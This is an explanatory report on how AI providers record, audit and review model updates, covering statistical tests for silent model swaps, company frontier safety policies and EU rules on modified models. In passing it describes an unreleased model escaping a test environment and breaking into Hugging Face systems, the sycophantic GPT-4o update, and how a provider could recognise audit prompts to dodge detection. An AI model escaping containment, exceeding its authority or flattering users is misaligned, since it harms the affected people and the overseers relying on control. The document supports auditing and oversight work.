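DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made a much larger swap in September 2026. It announced that from noon Beijing time on September 14, requests for its V4 Pro model would go to the smaller V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) puts the release of Flash about four days earlier. DeepSeek reported that Flash did better on its own tests. But a developer who had tested a product on V4 Pro would get a different model without changing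 any code. They would also have no Pro model to go back to until DeepSeek released V4.1 Pro, for which it gave no date. A list of new models would include V4.1 Flash but would not show that it now handled requests for V4 Pro.

### What a change record must hold

To decide which changes to review, a company needs a record of all of them, including changes to the code that assembles prompts and distributes requests. The table lists the fields of such a record, with Anthropic's April 2026 prompt line as an example.

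| Field | What it should contain | Example: the prompt line of April 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The part that changed: weights, prompt, router, filter, tool, setting or serving software | Claude Code's system prompt |
| Old and new version | Exact identifiers for both | The prompt without and with the length limits |
| Owner | A person who can explain the change and reverse it | Not public |
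| Time | Start and end, including each stage of a gradual rollout | April 16 to April 20 |
| Users reached | Products, models and share of traffic | Claude Code users on three models; number not public |
| Announcement | What the company told users, and when | Explained in the post-mortem; any earlier notice not specified |
| Review | The tests, their results, who approved the change and when | Several weeks of testing, no regressions found |
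| Means of reversal | The steps, and how long they take | Remove the line in a new release |

The version field needs more than a product name, since two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol have been used under one name. The number of users reached can also grow without further change to the component, so Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 29 would have needed its own entry, although it was nominally unrelated to Sonnet 4.

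The form has to accept "none" as an entry under review. If it demands a review, people in a hurry will write something that sounds like one, and the record will mislead anyone trying to find out what the company skipped. The company should also consider how it would reverse a change before releasing it. An engineer can remove a line from a prompt in minutes, but restoring the earlier GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

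Recording the exact time of each change helps when several changes overlap, as they did at Anthropic in both years. An engineer who gets a complaint that Claude became forgetful on March 27 can look up what changed on March 26. Without the record, the engineer has to work out what changed from inconsistent complaints.

### Checking the record against production logs

A record that employees fill in will miss changes made by employees who ignore the procedure. Whoever bypassed xAI's prompt review in May 2025 probably would not have recorded the change. A company therefore has to compare the record with what its servers actually did.

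The serving system can log identifiers for the weights, prompt, routing rule, filters, settings and software build with each answer. For files and text, the identifier can be a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters even a comma. The log doesn't need to contain the conversation.

A program then counts every combination of identifiers each hour and looks for an entry in the change record that covers it. If it finds none, it alerts an engineer to an unrecorded change. It should also look for entries with no matching traffic, which mean that the change never took effect or reached different users than planned.

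Suppose a model handles a million requests in an hour, and the identifiers match the record for all but 8,000 of them. Those 8,000 requests used the right weights but a server configuration meant for another product. They make up 0.8% of traffic, the same share as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault. They would barely change the average user rating, but the mismatches are easy to see because the expected number is zero.

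The prompt's hash has to come from the text the model receives, after all the other software has added its parts. A hash of the prompt file alone could have looked normal during the Grok incident of July 2025, because the old instructions came in through other code. Prompts also often contain the user's name or the date, which the software would need to replace with placeholders before hashing, or every conversation would look like a new version.

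Logs of this kind would miss faults that don't change any identifier, such as a hidden compiler bug that produces wrong answers. To catch these, a company can send the same test prompts to every type of server around the clock and compare the answers. People who can change production shouldn't be able to edit the logs, because they could hide their own changes.

### Model Equality Testing

Outsiders can see only a chatbot's answers, and its answers to the same question vary even when nothing has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a statistical problem of determining whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance.

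Suppose a developer wants to know whether a hosting company runs Meta's Llama 3 model as Meta published it. The developer picks 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue. They send each prompt ten times to a reference copy running Meta's published weights and ten times to the service, with the same settings, and get 250 answers from each.

The developer then measures how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word. (The number of positions at which they differ is the Hamming distance.) Averaging over many pairs gives

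distance = (similarity within the reference set) + (similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets).

Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should agree about as much as answers from the same set, and the distance should be close to zero. In a hypothetical example, if answers agree at 30% of positions within the reference set, 34% within the service's set and 25% between the two sets, the distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14.

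A distance of 0.14 could be due to chance. To check, the developer pools the answers to each prompt, shuffles the labels "reference" and "service", and calculates the distance again. The labels are now random, so any distance that remains is due to chance. The developer repeats this 1,000 times. If only eight of the shuffled distances are at least as large as 0.14, the p-value is about 0.008. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the developer would conclude that the service differs from the reference. At that threshold, about one in 20 tests of a service that matches the reference will raise a false alarm.

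In simulations with about ten answers per prompt and a significance threshold of 0.05, the test detected the median change 77.4% of the time. The changes included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which hides a pattern in the text. The test detected the mildest rounding of the weights much less often. After a model was trained on computer code for 42 further steps, the test detected the change more than half the time using Wikipedia prompts, so an auditor doesn't need to guess the subject of an update.

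In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) from nine hosting companies. They used a stricter threshold of 0.01, at which chance alone would flag fewer than one of the 31 on average, and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

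The reference is harder to get for closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. An auditor can compare a service with its own earlier answers, which detects a change but can't show whether the first version was what the company advertised. For resellers, the official service can act as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on three unofficial services that offer well-known models. At one, answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models' answers on both math and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts it used.

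### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Model Equality Testing is cheap to run once, but checking hundreds of endpoints every hour gets expensive. Two later methods need only the first token of an answer.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes using the probabilities that a model calculates before it picks a token. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities for the most likely tokens. The auditor sends the single letter "x" several times, asking for one token each time, then averages the log probability of each candidate token and compares these averages with earlier ones. Because the probabilities fluctuate slightly from request to request, the method also shuffles the labels that mark results as earlier or later, to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

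The second method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works without the probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a border input, its first token varies among the tied tokens, because rounding and small variations on the servers determine which one it outputs. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and then one token appears every time. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer.

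In a two-way tie, a false alarm happens if the model is unchanged but one of the two tokens fails to appear by chance. With three new answers, the probability that all three are the same is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. With ten, it falls to about 0.2%. A missed change is much less likely if the auditor collected 50 answers before the update. If the update broke the tie, the test misses it only if all 50 earlier answers were the winning token, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵⁰. Because three answers to one prompt give too many false alarms, the researchers average the results over five prompts.

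The table compares the methods on deliberately altered models. Its accuracy measure, the AUC, is the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

| Method | What the auditor compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
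| Log probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First tokens for five prompts | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The first three results come from the 2025 paper and the fourth from the 2026 paper, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so the AUC figures are only roughly comparable. In the 2026 tests, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero scored 0.61 for about the price of the border-input method, and 0.88 for $67 a year. Model Equality Testing probably does worse in both papers than in its original simulations because many of the changes are tiny, down to a single training step. Log probabilities are certainly cheaper than the algebra questions, but they may not be more accurate, because the margins of error overlap.

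A more practical drawback of log probabilities is that only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of the endpoints they tried for the 2026 paper. They could not use border inputs on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was in the hidden part.

Both teams also monitored real services. In the 2025 study, hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and host. The researchers found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints. In the 2026 study, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these, which occurred on January 29, when Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model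 to a different one with 14 billion.

So the evidence of silent swaps is much stronger for companies that host other developers' models than for OpenAI's own API. The tests provide little evidence about ChatGPT or Grok on X because they did not cover the consumer apps or their prompts.

### What a detected difference means

A statistical test can show that a service's answers have changed, but the change may be harmless. In one case from the 2025 study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. New chips, faster serving software or a safety fix can also cause the test to detect a change.

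Gao and colleagues found that larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy on programming problems, but the relationship was moderate, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation. Some services gave very different answers from each other but were about equally bad at programming. Accuracy at programming is also only one kind of quality, so somebody has to test separately for whether an update has made a model more sycophantic or worse with people in crisis.

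Harmful changes can also escape these tests. The 2026 study counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so it would have missed an episode like Grok's antisemitic posts, which lasted 16 hours. A prompt containing only the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a router that reacts to emotional messages. Anthropic's routing fault at first sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, so a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two bad ones. A company that wanted to hide its changes could also try to recognize the test prompts and answer them with the old model, though it would look very bad if anyone found out.

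A large and harmful change doesn't prove that the company skipped a review. OpenAI reviewed the sycophantic GPT-4o and Anthropic reviewed its Claude Code changes, but testing the models' answers would have given the same results if they had not. An outsider who detects a change knows when it happened and at which endpoint, but has to ask the company what it did. Chauvin and colleagues put this question to four providers in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

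## Company rules on which updates need review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written rules on which updates to review. The rules are part of their frontier safety policies, which describe how they intend to keep their most capable models from causing a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including these three. Rules based on such thresholds mostly require a review when a model may have become much more capable, so they leave out many updates to deployed models that are meant to change tone, helpfulness or speed.

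### OpenAI's rule for incremental updates

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated April 15, 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o update. In it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

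Section 3.2 covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with in a Safeguards Report, its account of the protections around a model. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only staff use them
- significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it
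- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (a distilled model is one trained to imitate another, usually larger, model)

A footnote narrows the last example. If OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model it has found to be below the High threshold, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. GPT-4o was below High, so the footnote applied to its personality updates.

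The footnote matters less now because OpenAI's leading models have crossed the threshold, but many updates to those models could still go unreviewed. Suppose OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for a model with High biological capability, and an updated version stays at High. The existing report already addresses the risk, so the general test in section 3.2 doesn't require a new review. OpenAI nevertheless repeated its capability tests for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, so either it counted them as frontier models or it did more than its rules required.

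When the framework covers a model, staff run "scalable evaluations", automated tests with warning levels that OpenAI has set in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI's top leadership can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

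OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", a term it does not define. The Decoder described a broader plan to publish them with each new model launch.

### Testing a model to learn whether to test it

The rule on incremental updates is circular. OpenAI has to measure an update's capabilities to learn whether the increase is "unexpectedly significant," but its framework guarantees that measurement only for models it already covers. A definition of a launch based on changes in behavior has a similar problem.

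Suppose a company makes 40 small updates in a year and expects no important gain from any of them. One update, which trains the model on more scientific text, makes it much better at fixing failed laboratory experiments. The rule covered that update from the start, but nobody had a reason to run the biology tests. The company could truthfully report that it had reviewed every update it knew to be covered.

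The problem is somewhat smaller in practice because engineers run ordinary math and coding tests on many updates, as they did for GPT-4o. A surprising jump in those scores would be a reason to investigate further. But a model could improve at virology without improving much at math, and the Safety Advisory Group can decide a doubtful case only if somebody refers it to them.

The word "unexpectedly" leaves another gap. If engineers set out to make a model much better at finding security flaws and succeed, the increase is significant but not unexpected. The sentence about incremental updates would not cover such a model, though other parts of section 3.2 probably would.

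One solution is to run quick tests on every update and use the results to choose which updates need more thorough tests. OpenAI comes close to this in the framework's introduction, where it argues for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases and occasional deeper checks on whether those tests still work, but it requires the automated tests only for covered models. The other solution is to trigger a review based on something the company can check without testing the model, such as the computing power used, the time since the last review, or whether the weights have changed.

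### OpenAI's new rules in 2026

OpenAI added an optional trigger of this kind in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It supplements the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document describes "light touch" evaluations for finding out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report, OpenAI's record of the model's systemic risks. OpenAI may run them on occasions such as the release of an updated model. The company knows when it is releasing an update, so this trigger avoids the circularity. But OpenAI wrote only that it "may from time to time" run such evaluations, and it did not specify which tests or promise to publish the results.

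OpenAI makes a firmer commitment on Model Reports. It will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. This could happen after further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, after OpenAI connects the model to its other systems in a riskier way, or after a serious incident.

Every six months OpenAI will also decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider updating a report necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last report update, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the European code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

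The six-month check can catch gains that build up gradually, because OpenAI would compare the model with the version in its last report rather than with last month's version. If each of six updates improves a model's score by 5%, each gain is small, but together they raise the score by about 34% (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). But a company that releases models as often as OpenAI does may frequently have a better one due within a month.

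The August 2026 overhaul followed a more serious failure in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The same mistake could defeat the rule on incremental updates, because a company that applies a safeguard only to models it expects to be dangerous won't apply it to a model whose capabilities it underestimates.

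OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It said the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework.

That promise was late by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. When it promised the revision on August 18, 2026, it had known for 11 days that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said on September 28 that the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. Constantin's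 *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and that the company denied it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a detailed summary in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

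Before staff can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays past coding tasks to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage.

A retrained version of a deployed model would presumably start in research and go through both reviews, but an edit to a system prompt or router would not, because no model moves from one stage to the next.

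### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's triggers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous capabilities at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods.

In October 2024 Anthropic changed its rule to require a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model qualified if its effective compute was at least four times as high, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order an assessment in other cases.

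Small improvements add up under this rule, as they do under OpenAI's six-month check. If each update raises effective compute by half, three updates multiply it by about 3.4 (1.5³), which is still below the limit. A fourth brings the total to about 5.1 and triggers the assessment. The time limit is cruder but harder to dispute, because estimating effective compute takes more judgment than counting months.

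In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0 of the policy. The company now commits to a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must discuss how that model affects the latest report's conclusions. A smaller update can wait for the next report, by which time people may have been using the updated model for months.

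Google DeepMind changed its rules in a similar way. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the third version, of September 2025, it assesses each new frontier model before the first external release, and later versions of that model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company gives no figure for "materially", so somebody has to judge each case. Still, engineers can use ordinary benchmarks to see whether performance has improved, so this trigger is less circular than OpenAI's.

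OpenAI also once had a numerical trigger. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Such triggers became less useful as companies found ways to improve models without much more training. When OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, it cited these methods as a reason for its more frequent releases.

| Policy | What triggers a review | What the review involves | Who settles doubtful cases | What the company publishes |
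|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Automated capability tests, then deeper ones if needed | Safety Advisory Group | Findings for "major deployments" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | A material change in risk; a check every six months; optionally, any updated model | A full risk assessment or lighter tests | Not specified for updates | System cards or other reports at launch |
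| Anthropic, policy in force from October 2024 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Comprehensive capability assessment | Responsible Scaling Officer | Summaries, usually in system cards |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | The calendar, or a significantly more capable model | A Risk Report, or a discussion of how the new model affects the last one | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports and system cards |
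| Google DeepMind, third version, September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a later version that performs materially better | Risk assessment against critical capability levels | Internal safety councils | Model cards and, for leading models, longer safety reports |

### The rules applied to three releases

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, one day before the date on its second Preparedness Framework. It published benchmark results but no system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6%, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o.

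OpenAI's decision on GPT-4.1 is defensible under section 3.2. OpenAI had already rated stronger reasoning models, such as o1, below High, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to cross a threshold. But GPT-4.1 had a new name, new weights and clearly different behavior, so it was a launch under all three plausible definitions. OpenAI's rule could exclude it only because the rule covers a small set of extreme dangers.

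An outside AI safety researcher, Owain Evans, soon reported that GPT-4.1, after further training on insecure code, gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects more often than GPT-4o did after the same training. A system card might have covered this. The model had been deliberately altered, so the result is weak evidence about the risk to ordinary users. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published some of its safety scores on a new web page.

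Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, 75 days after Opus 4. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose modestly, from 72.5% to 74.5%. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" by either of its criteria, so its policy required no further testing. The company ran automated tests anyway and published the results in an addendum to the Claude 4 system card.

The addendum also covered behavior tests, in which the share of harmless responses to requests that broke Anthropic's rules rose from 97.27% to 98.76%. A company can evidently repeat many of its tests for an update without redoing the whole review. But Anthropic ran these tests by choice, and under its policy it could have released the next such update without any of them.

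On May 28, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1-0528, which it called a "minor" upgrade to its R1 reasoning model. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 math competition rose from 70% to 87.5%, cutting its errors by more than half. Its reasoning averaged 23,000 tokens per question, up from 12,000. DeepSeek attributed the improvement to more computing power and better algorithms in post-training.

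Google DeepMind's rule would fit this update best, because the new version performed materially better. Under Anthropic's rule at the time, whether the update needed review would have depended on an estimate of effective compute, because only about four months had passed since the original R1. OpenAI's rule is the hardest to apply. The increase was significant, but it may not have been unexpected, because DeepSeek had been working toward it. It is also unclear from the better math scores whether the model had become more useful to someone building a weapon.

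None of these rules bound DeepSeek, which is not among the nine companies METR lists as having capability thresholds. In July 2026 it was one of three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), along with xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek also released the weights of R1-0528 for anyone to download, so it could not have recalled copies that people had saved, whereas OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update within days. If anything, an update to an open-weight model needs more review before release, even if its developer calls it minor.

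### Why a personality change escapes the rules

The GPT-4o update whose main fault was sycophancy toward users would not have triggered a capability review at any of the three companies. It was somewhat better at math and science, but nobody suggested that it could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Nine days earlier, OpenAI had removed a related risk, persuasion, from the Preparedness Framework, where it had been one of the original categories. In the second version, OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

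The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A model could do a great deal of harm without causing any one incident that large. For example, the mental health crises that The New York Times found among ChatGPT users happened in separate conversations over many months.

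The framework's four risk categories include harmful manipulation, by which OpenAI mainly means influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, but it applies only to models powerful enough to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Less powerful chatbots can still mislead users, for example by telling someone that a bad business plan is brilliant.

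Behavior has become a larger part of OpenAI's reviews since the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now has alignment tests that can block a model before staff use it. These tests mainly check whether an agent breaks out of its restrictions or exceeds its authority, so a flattering chatbot could pass all of them.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in a blog post to explicitly approve model behavior for each launch, which comes much closer to covering sycophancy. The Frontier Governance Framework, published a year later, has no risk category for sycophancy.

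### The argument over lighter review

The companies have a reasonable case for reviewing updates less thoroughly than new models. Laboratory studies and expert red teaming take time, and repeating them for every change would delay updates or occupy experts with models that have barely changed. OpenAI also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones, as it did for the August versions of GPT-5.6.

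Delaying an update can also hurt users. When OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, each extra week of review would have left those people with the worse model.

OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to reports that The Decoder cited in April 2025. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He later defended how OpenAI handled GPT-4.1, saying the model introduced no new ways to interact with it and was not more intelligent than o3.

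Critics thought this missed the purpose of a safety report. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing a company has done. Without a system card, outsiders can't tell whether a company did a light review or none at all.

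The companies also decide for themselves what counts as "frontier", "major", "notable" or "material", often while they are competing to release the model. An internal group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can correct a bad decision, but its members work for the same company.

The companies' argument is strongest for expensive capability tests. If a model already has safeguards for High biological capability and an update changes only its tone, another laboratory study would probably reveal little. The argument is much weaker for behavior tests, because the update changes how the model behaves, and automated tests for sycophancy or emotional reliance cost far less than a study with human participants. A company could sensibly skip the biology study and still require the behavior tests, but the capability thresholds in these policies give it no reason to treat the two differently.

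### What OpenAI now publishes about updates

OpenAI publishes much more about its updates than it did in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 and the GPT-4o update without safety reports. It began by publishing more about models with new names. The monitoring service ConductAtlas saved a list from OpenAI's safety page that shows ten documents, from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025 to the GPT-5.3-Codex card of early 2026. Several, including the ones for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, are addenda or updates to earlier cards. Only one, the late addendum on sensitive conversations, covers a new version of a chat model that kept its name.

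By the fall of 2026, such documents had become more common. Of the eight most recent entries on OpenAI's deployment safety page, two covered updates that kept the model's name, both of them October updates to GPT-6 Luna.

These numbers are small, and they do not measure what share of its updates OpenAI documents. The list has no entries for changes to prompts or routing. OpenAI has expanded its reporting but has not adopted a written rule requiring a report for every update.

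OpenAI also updates its cards after publishing them. It released the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and revised the alignment section six days later. On September 22 it corrected health scores that a configuration error had affected, and added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A dated log at the top of the card lists all of these changes.

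## Legal rules on modified models

A company that changes a model has legal duties in addition to its own safety policy, which it can rewrite. The European Union's rules have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. These laws focus on the largest models and on catastrophic or society-wide harm, and they mostly let the developer judge whether an update is important enough to report.

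### One model for its whole life

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). Under Article 55, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market (the "provider") must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers.

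The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run and including everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. A provider that retrains a model therefore has little room to argue that it has made a new one, or that it finished its review when it launched the original. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distill, quantize and merge models so often that it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins.

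An update is not a new model, but the provider must keep assessing the model's risks for as long as it is in use. The Commission expects providers to combine continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions. Product names do not affect whether a model counts as new. Products with different names could be one model if they share a pre-training run, and a model from a new run is new even if the company keeps the old name.

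Read literally, the definition has the odd effect of giving updates to older models more time to comply. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this extension to a model's entire lifecycle. GPT-4o was on the market in 2024, so on this reading the extension would cover an update to it today, and perhaps also a new product built on the same pre-training run.

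The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to withdraw the model.

### Changes by another company

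A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 2 × 10²⁵.

A company that can't determine or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. If the modification uses more compute than that, the company has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test.

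The one-third test applies only to companies other than the original developer. Lawyers at Orrick read the guidelines the same way in *EU Commission* (2025). OpenAI therefore couldn't stop assessing its own model on the grounds that a personality update might use only a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is binding but contains little detail on updates. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes what a signatory must do when its model changes. Independent experts drafted the code's safety chapter. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet these commitments.

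A provider that does not sign the code must still comply with Article 55. It has to explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not prove that a company has obeyed the law, but the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code and may count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine.

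The code has two levels of review. Signatories run "lighter-touch" tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of training or a change in who can use the model. They must describe and justify these triggers in their safety framework. In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

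The company records the results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company has to explain in the report why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report also covers how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, so the AI Office should learn of some updates in advance.

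The signatory must update the report and redo the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks have been "materially undermined". One example in the code is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its setting lets it do, such as use a tool. Further post-training, new tools and longer thinking time can cause such a change.

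| Situation | What the signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It puts a new model on the market | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release |
| It deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its reasons for accepting the risks | Full assessment and updated report | Before the change reaches the market |
| Something else undermines those reasons, such as a serious incident or a better test | Full assessment and updated report | A "reasonable" time after it finds out |
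| The model is among its most capable, and nothing else has required an update | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| It has approved an updated report | Give the AI Office access | Five business days |

The signatory can send a report up to 15 business days late if it immediately supplies a shorter interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still finish the assessment before it releases the change.

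The code's exceptions to the six-month update are nearly the same as those in OpenAI's framework. But OpenAI's test is whether capabilities have *materially* changed, while the code exempts a company only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed". Under the code, a company that retrained its best model in March to be warmer would probably have to include the change in its next report, even if the change was too small to require an earlier report.

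A full assessment can be slow. Samwald and colleagues suggest giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, so a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks has a strong incentive to conclude that an update is not material.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

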